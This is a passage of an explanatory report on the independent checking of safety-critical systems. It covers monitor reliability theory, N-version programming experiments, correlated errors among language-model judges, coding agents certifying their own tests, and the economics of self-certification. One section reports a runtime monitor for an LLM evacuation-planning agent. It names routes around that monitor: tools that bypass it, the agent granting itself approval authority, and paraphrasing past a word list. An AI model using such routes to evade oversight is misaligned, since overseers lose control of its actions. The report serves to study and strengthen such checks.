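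This multiplication is valid because imperfection does not vary from one situation to the next. A and B are both more likely to fail on harder demands, so their failures are linked. But whether B is imperfect is a fact about the whole channel, settled when the engineers finished building it. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore doesn't help predict whether the next pedestrian will have the sun behind them. Zhao and colleagues use two urns to illustrate this. One holds every situation the system could meet, with a black ball for each one in which A fails. The other holds every program that B's developers might have written, with a black ball for each flawed one. Drawing a program from the second urn does not affect the later draw from the first.

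If the shuttle's planner fails once in 1,000 dangerous situations and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the bound is one failure in 100,000 such situations. The 1 in 100 is the chance that the monitor ever misses a hazard, not the share of hazards it misses. The bound conservatively assumes that an imperfect monitor is no help at all. In that case, this shuttle and every other with the same design would fail once in 1,000 dangerous situations, as they would with no monitor. One in 100,000 is the average over this case and the far more likely one, in which the monitor never misses a hazard.

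A "perfect" channel here has no design faults that lead to dangerous failures. The term does not cover hardware failures, whose probability engineers can add separately. A channel that has been proved correct may still be imperfect because its specification may be wrong, but a proof is good evidence of perfection, as are a simple design and a clean test record. One failure in the final tests disproves the claim, and the maker must replace the channel.

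Littlewood and Rushby think a chance of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is credible for well-analysed software, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such a figure. Aviation guidelines already reflect similar reasoning, suggesting that a level A function can combine a level A monitor with a main channel built to the less strict level C.

### Uncertainty in the world and in the assessor

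The theorem assumes that the two probabilities are known, but in practice an assessor can only estimate them. Littlewood and Rushby therefore distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the assessor's incomplete knowledge. Uncertainty about which situation the shuttle will meet next is aleatory, because it would remain even if the assessor knew how often each situation occurs. Uncertainty about the planner's long-run failure rate is epistemic, because the rate is a fixed number that the assessor does not know but can estimate more accurately with more testing.

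Even if the planner's failures are independent of flaws in the monitor, the assessor's beliefs about the two may not be. If the planner fails a test, the assessor may wonder whether the company misunderstood the job, and so doubt the monitor as well. Suppose the assessor thinks the shuttle's makers are equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful company's planner would fail once in 10,000 situations, and its monitor would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. For a careless company, both figures would be 19 times worse. The averages are 1 in 1,000 for the planner and 1 in 100 for the monitor, and their product is 1 in 100,000. But averaging the products for the two kinds of company gives about 1.8 in 100,000, because the careless company has both the worse planner and the worse monitor.

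Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links come only from something common to both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misread requirement. They have the assessor put all of this suspicion into one number, C, the probability that a common fault defeats both channels for certain. The bound then becomes, to a close and slightly pessimistic approximation:

C + (probability that A fails) × (probability that B is imperfect)

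They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for any claim about common-cause faults. With 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for the channels, the total is 2 in 100,000. If the maker then improves both channels to 1 in 10,000, their product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the total is still just over 1 in 100,000. Beyond that point, verifying the monitor further adds almost no reliability, and the maker would do better to look for what the two channels share.

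Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, avoids C by making a weaker claim. The assessor multiplies the two claimed probabilities and adds the doubts about them. If the assessor is 95 per cent confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 times, and 90 per cent confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up to 15 per cent. The assessor can then be 85 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million times, regardless of how the two beliefs are related.

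### Monitors that intervene when they should not

The analysis so far covers only missed dangers. A monitor can also act when there is no danger, and the planner's competence gives no protection then because the monitor can cause harm alone. In their analysis of false alarms, Littlewood and Rushby add the risks from both kinds of failure, multiplying the rate of each by the severity of its consequences. The rate of missed dangers is the planner's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting danger. The rate of false alarms is the rate at which an imperfect monitor would raise them times the probability that the monitor is imperfect at avoiding them. Each rate also needs an allowance for mechanisms that the planner and monitor share, such as sensors.

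Suppose the shuttle's planner makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect at catching dangers and a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect at avoiding needless stops. Leaving the shared mechanisms aside, the shuttle suffers an unprotected error about once in a million hours. If a monitor with the second flaw would brake needlessly once in 100 hours, the expected rate of needless stops is one in 10,000 hours, a hundred times higher. A needless stop is less serious than a collision, but it can throw a standing patient to the floor. If it does a tenth as much harm on average, the monitor cuts the total risk about ninefold, compared with a hundredfold if only missed dangers are counted.

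Littlewood and Rushby discuss two incidents that show what false alarms can do. In one, in May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank for a time. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and reset an electronic data connection. The roll rates were real, and the monitor had worked as its designers specified.

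In the other case, the designers probably tried too hard to avoid false alarms. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines. The tanks feeding them had run dry because the main fuel computers had failed to transfer fuel from other tanks, which held plenty. A separate device measured the fuel level and could warn of a shortage, but the aircraft's warning computer used its signal only when it classed both main fuel computers as failed, which it had not done. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added this condition because the main computers could measure the fuel level more accurately. The two would have preferred a monitor that checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks. It could have raised the alarm much earlier, and a false alarm would have required little more than troubleshooting by the crew.

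They generally advise taking the monitor's rules from the safety case rather than the software's detailed requirements, because critical software usually meets its requirements and the fault often lies in the requirements themselves.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three metrics for monitors that check machine-learned perception. "Safety gain" compares the system with and without its monitor, "residual hazard" compares the monitored system with an ideal one, and "availability cost" is how much the monitor reduces the system's performance. Safety gain ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when the monitor makes the system more dangerous.

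### Quasi-perfect channels

Testing can show that a channel rarely fails, but it is a poor way to show that the channel never will. Zhao and colleagues point out that a long run without failures is consistent with both a perfect program and one that fails once in a billion times. In earlier work, they found that if an assessor starts with only a few cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successes might not raise the assessor's confidence that a program is perfect.

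They therefore replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning that the channel's failure probability is below a threshold, ε, so small that its users would probably never see a failure. A reactor that calls on its protection system twice a year for 50 years makes 100 demands, so an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99 per cent chance of no failure. The shuttle would need a far stricter threshold. If each of 100 shuttles needed its monitor once a week for ten years, the fleet would make 52,000 demands, and the same 99 per cent chance would require an ε of about 1 in 5 million.

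The new bound adds a small term to the old one. If q is the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, then:

probability that the system fails ≤ ε × (1 − q) + (probability that A fails) × q

The first part covers the case in which B is quasi-perfect and fails with probability at most ε. The second covers the case in which B is not quasi-perfect, and again assumes that B then fails whenever A does. Setting ε to zero gives Littlewood and Rushby's theorem. If ε is 1 in 10 million, the planner fails once in 1,000 times and q is 1 in 100, the bound is 1.01 in 100,000, almost the same as before. With the reactor's ε of 1 in 10,000, it would be about 11 in 100,000, so a loose definition of quasi-perfection soon adds more to the first part than it takes off the second.

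Evidence now counts for more. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the assessor starts 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of the programs from B's development process are perfect. They set ε at 1 in a million.

| Demands without a failure | Upper limit on the chance that B is not perfect | Upper limit on the chance that B is not quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
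| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 0.0001% |

The two approaches differ little until the tests run well past a million demands (1/ε), which is more than few projects could run. The starting beliefs are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. In another of the paper's examples, an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of two claims, that A fails less than once in 100,000 times and that q is below 1 in 100. If the assessor can say nothing more, the worst case is a system that fails 5 per cent of the time, because the remaining doubt allows for A always failing and B being bad at the same time. If the assessor is also certain that A fails no more than once in 1,000 times and that q is no more than 1 in 10, the worst case falls to about 5 failures in a million.

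A reviewer of the paper doubted that assessors who might face legal consequences would be any more willing to state these few figures than to describe their beliefs in full. Zhao and colleagues replied that their method makes the task much easier, and that an assessor who cannot supply even these figures should not make a claim.

### From a reactor to an open road

A reactor suits this theory unusually well. Its protection system measures physical quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow, and shutting the reactor down is safe. Months may pass between demands on the system, so one demand has little to do with the next. A drone monitor that only enforces a virtual fence also fits the theory fairly well, since it compares a position with a line on a map. A monitor for a vehicle on a public road fits less well because it has to know what is around the vehicle.

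A vehicle learns about its surroundings through a model, which it usually builds with machine-learned perception. According to *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), engineers who follow the traditional approach to dependability hold that nobody can assure the accuracy of such a model. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) accepts that a self-driving car's monitor may also have to use AI, and calls for AI-based checkers that differ in design from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable.

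Nobody could plausibly claim that a neural network trained to recognise pedestrians is perfect, so the assessor would have to put its probability of imperfection at 1. The theorem's bound would then equal the planner's failure rate. The monitor might still prevent many accidents, but the bound would not reflect this, and to show the benefit the assessor would again need a covariance that nobody knows. Quasi-perfection would also be hard to claim, given how small ε must be for a fleet. A learned monitor may also need other monitors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a learned monitor for driving perception and assumes that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves its operational design domain.

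The shuttle's radar monitor needs no learned perception, so one can still claim that it may be perfect, but its rule covers only obstacles. If 1 in 50 of the planner's dangerous errors fall outside that rule, the bound on the shuttle's failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100,000, with the planner still failing once in 1,000 situations and the monitor still having a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. If the rule missed one error in five, the shuttle would fail once in 5,000 situations even with a flawless monitor. Littlewood and Rushby describe this as a question of the rule's reliability, since a rule may indicate danger well in some situations and badly in others. They see little point in demanding a near-perfect monitor for a rule that is a poor guide to the danger.

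The planner's figure is also harder to keep up to date than the monitor's. An estimate from testing holds only if each kind of situation comes up as often in the tests as in service, so a new route or a snowy winter may invalidate it. It also holds only for the version tested. Littlewood and colleagues recommend the cautious approach of treating software as a new program after every fix and counting only the failure-free running since then. A proof about the monitor still holds after the planner is updated, but the planner's failure rate is one of the two numbers multiplied together. If a maker released a new planner every month and still wanted to claim one failure in 1,000 from testing alone, with 99 per cent confidence, it would have to put each version through another 4,600 dangerous situations without a failure.

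## Experiments on separate checkers of software and AI agents

Researchers have run experiments to measure how often separately built components fail together. The best-known experiment concerns N-version programming, in which several programmers write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. Engineers were already using the idea in the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two programs and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Claims about the method's reliability assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

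### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student worked alone from the same specification to write a program that read simulated radar echoes and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program checked fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 true-or-false results per test.

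Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because a common set might have filtered out faults that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a reference program from an earlier study. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1 per cent of its tests. Most of the students had underestimated how reliable their own programs were. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those.

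If the programs failed independently, the chance that none fails on a given test would be the product of their success rates. Subtracting that and the chance that exactly one fails from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail. According to a recent Shape of Code blog post, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, this would happen on about 127 of the million tests, a tenth of the observed number. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, which measures the gap between the observed and expected numbers in standard deviations, was 100.51. A value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

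The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first.

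Students at the two universities made some of the same mistakes despite having different teachers and working 3,000 miles apart. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

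Voting among separately written programs still improved reliability. On average, a single program failed in 7 tests out of 10,000, while a majority of three failed in about 4 out of 100,000, about one-seventeenth as often. If the failures had been independent, an average trio would have failed in about one test in a million, based on the programs' individual failure rates. Assuming independence would therefore have overstated the benefit by a factor of nearly forty.

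### The dispute over method

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped propose N-version programming, criticised the experiment for years, as did three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the critics' arguments in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics, researchers at UCLA, mainly argued that a stricter development method would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In their own experiment, with six versions in six languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that voting compares outputs, so it matters whether programs fail on the same input, which different faults can cause. The UCLA researchers had not published failure rates or a test of independence. Their testing found five faults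 after acceptance, and two were identical, which fits the suspicion that shared mistakes are the most likely to survive testing.

The critics also called the programming casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had done their own testing first, and that the 200 tests only screened programs for the experiment. The students' programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, although one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs.

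Critics also complained about scale, because the 1986 specification was six pages long and the UCLA one was 64. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the longer document prescribed algorithms and even the order of some steps, which left its programmers less room to write different programs. Both sets of programs were tiny by industrial standards.

The best evidence supporting Knight and Leveson came from a NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of their critics. The team collected 20 programs from four universities, ran them on 921,000 inputs and also found that failures were not independent. The criticism that holds up best is that students are not professionals, but it applies equally to the critics' own experiments. Knight and Leveson had also claimed less than their critics suggested. They advised against relying on N-version programming in crucial systems where the reliability analysis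 assumes independent failures, but they never said that it does not work.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Few companies would pay for 27 versions of a program, but coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code on their own, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification, word for word, to 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

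One mistake accounts for most of the shared failures. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is much bigger than the smallest circle that encloses them when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by several companies' agents. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed exactly the same tests.

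Ron and colleagues also tried every possible trio of programs with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, which they consider strong evidence for the method. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that had 10,469 failures, more than half the total. The other 47 programs averaged about 173. Voting removes a mistake that only one program in a trio makes, but when two use the wrong circle, they outvote the correct one.

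### Errors that language models share

Coding agents depend on language models, which also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it gave too much credit to models weaker than itself because it accepted the wrong answers they shared.

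An assessor who asks several models for a verdict therefore gets less evidence than the same number of independent judges would provide. A group of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ is worth roughly n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for models that choose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5 independent judges.

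Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, acting as judges, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, barely better than one of them alone.

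Weak and strong models shared few errors. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. This did not always improve the verdicts. On one of the two datasets, the three leading models scored 93.3 per cent and the mixed panel 91.5.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. High confidence may not screen out such errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes wrong answers that an OpenAI model and Anthropic's models shared with high confidence, though on only 46 science questions. Buying the planner's model from one company and the monitor's from another would not be enough reason for the shuttle's maker to treat their errors as independent.

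### A coding agent's tests against a separate verifier's

A coding agent usually writes the tests for its own program and reports the work finished when they pass, which is a form of self-certification. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) compared these tests with those of a separate verifier. The builder was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the main verifier was the same model in a fresh context, where it saw neither the builder's conversation nor its tests. The verifier wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the program and added more.

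The task was to build three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans. Sion and April wrote the first themselves and had models from two other companies write the others. Each of the 46 planted faults was a small edit to a correct reference program, and the edited program passed a few basic tests but failed a fuller, hidden set. They ran each service five times, producing 15 programs, and set their two main hypotheses before starting.

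| Who wrote the tests | What they worked from | Planted faults detected | Correct programs blocked, of 15 | Blocked after repair of the test software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, basic tests and its own program | 85.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification only | 90.6% | 13 | 6 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and program | 93.7% | 11 | 6 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, then program | 95.4% | 14 | 8 |
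| Another company's model (GPT-5.5) | Specification first, then program | 85.1% | 4 | 0 |

The two-stage verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The advantage came from two of the three services. On the third, both found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

A customer who retries a payment should pay only once, even after logging out and in again. The builder's program handled this correctly, but the builder's tests didn't cover it. Two of the planted faults linked the information used to recognize a retry to the login session instead of the customer. The builder's tests caught these faults in none of ten attempts (two faults, five runs each), and the verifier caught them in six.

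All 15 of the builder's own programs were correct, so the verifier had no bad release to prevent. The experiment shows only that the builder's tests were not thorough, which would matter when a later change broke something. It had no case in which the builder misread the specification and wrote tests that repeated the mistake, but this does happen in harder work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts by agents to write engineering simulations. In 71 of them, the program and the agent's own reference calculations shared the same unchecked assumption or error.

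The separate verifier also raised false alarms. When its raw results were used as a release gate, the two-stage verifier blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Sion and April traced most of the blocks to their own test software, which ran certain tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program, including the reference. They noticed the problem when a builder, told to fix its program, answered that the tests were broken. Rerunning the tests properly cut the blocks across all four verifier arrangements from 42 to 20, but the two-stage verifier still blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its tests were actually wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a correct program when the gate blocks on any failure. No faulty program reached the gate, so the experiment could not measure how many it would have stopped.

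Working from the specification alone also helped the verifier notice ambiguities. Sion and April had deliberately left some points in the first service vague, such as whether a blank payment key is valid. The verifier that started from the specification raised that question in most runs, while the builder and the verifier that saw the program from the start never did.

### Another session or another model

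GPT-5.5 found fewer faults than the fresh session of the builder's own model, doing worse on 13 faults and better on none. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so they cannot tell whether this happened because the models came from different companies or because they differed in ability.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by one Claude model, and had several models list the problems. On a measure that combines errors found with false reports, a fresh session of Claude scored 28.6 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 32.3, which was not a significant difference. A review in the original conversation scored 27.1, which was not significantly worse than the fresh session. These results support fresh contexts less strongly than Sion and April's do, perhaps because Song's reviewers only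 listed problems, while Sion and April's verifiers ran tests.

Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. One review by each found 57 per cent of the planted errors, against 43 per cent for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as one by each model, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer. Song also warns that the records of the Claude sessions cannot be checked against the model's raw output.

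Finding planted errors may also be easier than finding real ones. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, took wrong programs that agents had written for tasks from real software projects, paired each with a correct one by the same agent, and asked ten models to judge them. The models were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Seven accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong programs, and the other three rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones.

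### A monitor between an agent and its tools

Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes is too late if the agent sends messages or moves records as it goes. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) put a monitor between the language model that proposes an agent's actions and the software that carries them out. The monitor tries each action on a copy of a simulated world, checks the result against its rules, and lets the real action proceed only if the rules permit it. This is the same kind of run-time assurance that protects the shuttle, except that it uses policies instead of stopping distances.

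The main example is an agent that plans military medical evacuations. An aircraft with protective medical markings may not carry anything outside its medical role. The agent requests the markings, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list, and sends the aircraft over the line. Each step is acceptable by itself, but the amended list mentions ammunition in a free-text note, and crossing the line with ammunition under medical markings breaks the rule. A filter that checks one action at a time has no record of the markings or cargo when the aircraft crosses.

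The monitor combines three checks:

- The spatial check uses a map of both physical places and computer systems. It can tell whether a landing site is too close to a threat, and whether a patient's record could reach an unapproved system through a data channel that the agent opened earlier.
- The temporal check remembers past events. It requires, for example, that someone approved a launch within a set period beforehand, and that an urgent patient leaves within the hour.
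- The semantic check reads free text for signs of things like patient details or ammunition. It uses a fixed list of words, so the monitor treats a match as a presumed violation, and the operator decides whether to refuse such cases or pass them to a person.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine legitimate missions. Without a monitor, all nine attacks succeeded. Each check alone let seven through, and the best pair let three through. All three checks together let one through when the monitor referred presumed violations to a person, and none when it refused them. They refused no legitimate missions. A filter that judged each action separately let six attacks through and refused three legitimate missions. A second set of attacks, on military supply convoys, gave identical figures, but the researchers had built it as a copy of the first. Because nine attacks is a small sample,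 they also generated 400 random variations for each setting. The monitor made no mistakes on these, which puts its true miss rate below about 2 per cent for attacks of the same families.

In the next experiment, planners could react when the monitor refused an action. A scripted planner that did not know the rules on sharing records broke them in 77 per cent of 400 simulated missions without the monitor and in none with it. With the monitor, the share of missions that delivered the record fell from 100 to 85 per cent, because the other 60 missions had no permitted facility within reach. When the planner was a small language model with a malicious instruction in its input, 6 of 12 missions ended in a violation without the monitor and none of 12 with it. The monitor also refused an average of 4.6 actions per mission when there was no attack.

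The guarantee explicitly assumes that every action passes through the monitor, that the monitor can detect every relevant change in the world, and that it can identify who issued each approval. Kekatos and colleagues found that their own system violated the first and third assumptions. Three tools, including one for copying records, could put a patient's record somewhere forbidden without triggering the spatial check. The agent could also grant itself the authority to release a record and use it to pass the temporal check, although the spatial check happened to stop the release.

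They repaired both defects and reran every experiment, but do not claim to have found all such gaps. An assessor would have to check every tool the agent can use, much as the shuttle's assessor would trace the wiring to the brakes. An attacker can get past the word list more simply, by paraphrasing.

### What the checker knows that the builder does not

Kekatos and colleagues closed the second gap by accepting approvals only from someone other than the agent. This suggests that some kinds of separation helped more than others because a checker is most useful when the party it checks did not produce its evidence and cannot alter it.

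Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment supports this. They gave ten coding agents series of 20 requests from real software projects, with each request building on the code left by the earlier ones. They checked every step with hidden tests written by the projects' own developers. On average, the agents completed 95 per cent of the requests when given them individually, but only 51 per cent of the series. The agents mostly failed to notice their own mistakes and then built on them. When the earlier code had been checked, agents did almost as well building on their own work as on the human developers' code.

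Telling the agent once that verification had failed, and giving it one chance to repair its work, raised the completion rate to 59 per cent. Restarting the agent in a fresh session without the message did not help, so the gain came from the outside verdict. Naming the failed test helped more than repeating the message. However, the repairs broke a previously working feature in 3 to 9 per cent more of the series.

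In Sion and April's study, the fresh context helped because the verifier interpreted the specification itself and wrote its own tests. Using a different model might help further, but that model needs to be at least as capable, and the gain is limited because the best models share some errors. Different people write different algorithms but still make mistakes on the same hard geometry. A checker placed in the path of an action can stop it before it happens, which a reviewer or a test suite can't do, but it can't stop actions that don't go through it.

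The size of the tasks limits what anyone can conclude. Knight and Leveson's programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and many faults in large systems arise from interactions between components. Sion and April's services were so easy to build that the builder made no mistakes, while Cuadron and Gupta's agents made many on real projects. Kekatos and colleagues wrote both the rules and the attacks on them, and used a simulation where the monitor's information was nearly always correct. A real evacuation would include late reports and wrong positions.

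The experiments varied what the IEEE standard calls technical independence, but they never changed who employed the checker, who paid for the work or who could overrule the result.

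## Why it matters who chooses and pays the assessor

Suppose the shuttle's maker can launch next month or spend another six months testing on wet roads. In this invented example, launching early is worth $2 million to the company but adds a 5 per cent chance of a crash that does $60 million of harm. The expected harm is $3 million, which is more than the company gains. But if the company would pay only 40 per cent of the harm, through damages, fines and lost sales, its own expected cost is $1.2 million, and launching early leaves it with an expected gain of $800,000. Passengers and pedestrians bear the other $1.8 million of expected harm.

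This gap is the main argument against self-certification, and it matters even if nobody lies. The 5 per cent is a judgement, and engineers who have spent years on the shuttle may sincerely put it at 2 per cent, which makes an early launch look right for everyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about companies that build the most capable AI systems. It argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", because they bear the risks but can scrutinise very little. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the answer too.

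### The case for self-certification

The maker of an autonomous vehicle knows it better than an outside assessor could. Its engineers know which sensor drifts in cold weather and which part of the planner they rewrote in a hurry. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), the US car industry's trade association, told the road safety regulator that it doubted the ability of independent bodies to assess automated vehicles. It asked the regulator to let makers certify their own safety cases, as they already certify ordinary cars under federal standards. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), some AI developers claim that their expertise lets them get better performance from their own models in tests. If so, a less skilled outsider could underestimate a model's capabilities and therefore its danger.

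Self-certification also leaves the consequences with the company. In the invented example, the maker would choose to wait if it expected to pay more than two-thirds of the harm. Courts can raise that share by awarding damages, regulators by ordering recalls, and customers by going elsewhere. An outside certificate might weaken this pressure by giving the maker someone to share the blame with. But liability applies only after the harm, and only if somebody traces the crash to a fault in the shuttle. The company also cannot pay more than it has, so a start-up with $15 million in assets faces an expected loss of at most $750,000, however high the damages.

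Outside review takes time and people too. The Alliance warned that a burdensome programme would discourage companies from joining, leaving the regulator with less data. If the shuttle is safer than the minibus it replaces, delaying it for review also exposes people to avoidable risk. In aviation, manufacturers' staff do much of the certification work under delegation. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration, told a Senate hearing that ending this arrangement would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion (AIN, 2019). Elwell was defending the system after two Boeing 737 Max crashes, and his estimate assumes that the regulator would do all the work itself. Private assessors could do some of it at the industry's expense.

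The Alliance represents the companies that would bear the cost, and its letter gives no example of an assessor who was unable to do the job. But it also says that self-certification needs an objective standard, and this condition is important. A regulator can check a maker's declared stopping distance by buying the vehicle and repeating the test, but there is no such test of whether a safety case has covered every hazard.

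### Outside assessors who need the client

An outside assessor has a similar problem if the maker hires it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade the auditor's independence from 0 to 3 by who controls the auditor:

- 0: the developer reviews itself.
- 1: another team in the same reporting line does the review.
- 2: a separate organisation does it, and the audited company pays.
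- 3: someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access.

They place most third-party audits of algorithms at grade 2.

Brundage and colleagues support paying the auditor the same fee whatever the verdict, but they do not think this safeguard is enough. The auditor may still expect future work and continued access to the company's systems to depend on a favourable finding. Access matters even to an auditor who takes no fee. In other fields, rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's income. Firms that audit only leading AI developers would find it hard to stay under that limit because there are so few such developers.

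NHTSA (2024), the US road safety regulator, proposed conflict-of-interest rules for assessors in AV STEP, a voluntary programme for self-driving vehicles. An assessor could not belong to a company with a financial interest in the application, hold such an interest itself or take a fee that depended on the outcome. Companies' internal audit departments would not qualify. An assessor that had helped to design the vehicle would have to disclose this, but NHTSA would not automatically reject its work. These bans would not cover an assessor that hopes the same maker will hire it again, although NHTSA said it would look for other conflicts case by case.

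An assessor at grade 2 usually has less to gain from a pass than the developer has, because a fail could lose the assessor some fees but could prevent the developer from launching.

### When a false pass pays

A simple condition shows when an assessor gains by passing a system that should fail:

value of future business × chance that an honest fail loses it > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose the shuttle's maker would give the assessor another $200,000 of work over the next few years, and the assessor has a 50 per cent chance of losing that work if it honestly fails the shuttle. The assessor then gains $100,000 on average from a false pass. If there is a 5 per cent chance that someone finds out, and the fine and lost reputation would cost $1 million, the expected penalty is only $50,000. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

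| Arrangement | Gain from a false pass | Expected penalty | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker chooses the assessor | $200,000 × 0.5 = $100,000 | 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000 | Yes |
| A regulator assigns assessors at random | $200,000 × 0 = $0 | $50,000 | No |
| The maker chooses, and a second assessor re-checks one case in five | $100,000 | 0.24 × $1 million = $240,000 | No |
| Random assignment, and the maker offers a $60,000 bribe | $60,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
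| Random assignment and re-checks, with the same bribe | $60,000 | $240,000 | No |

Random assignment affects the left side of the condition. The maker no longer decides who gets the next job, so the assessor loses nothing by failing a system. Re-checks, or back-checks, affect the right side. If a back-check always exposes a false pass, checking one case in five raises the chance of detection from 5 to 24 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.8). The two measures work better together, because a maker can still bribe a randomly assigned assessor, and back-checks raise the price of the bribe.

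The condition leaves out the money an assessor saves by not doing the work. An assigned assessor on a fixed fee could skip the work, keep the money and invent the results, so random assignment still requires a fee that covers the cost of the work, as well as some chance of detection. Not every assessor makes this calculation, but if makers choose their assessors, they can pass over the honest ones, and the market will favour lenient assessors even if no individual ever changes a verdict.

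### The Gujarat trial

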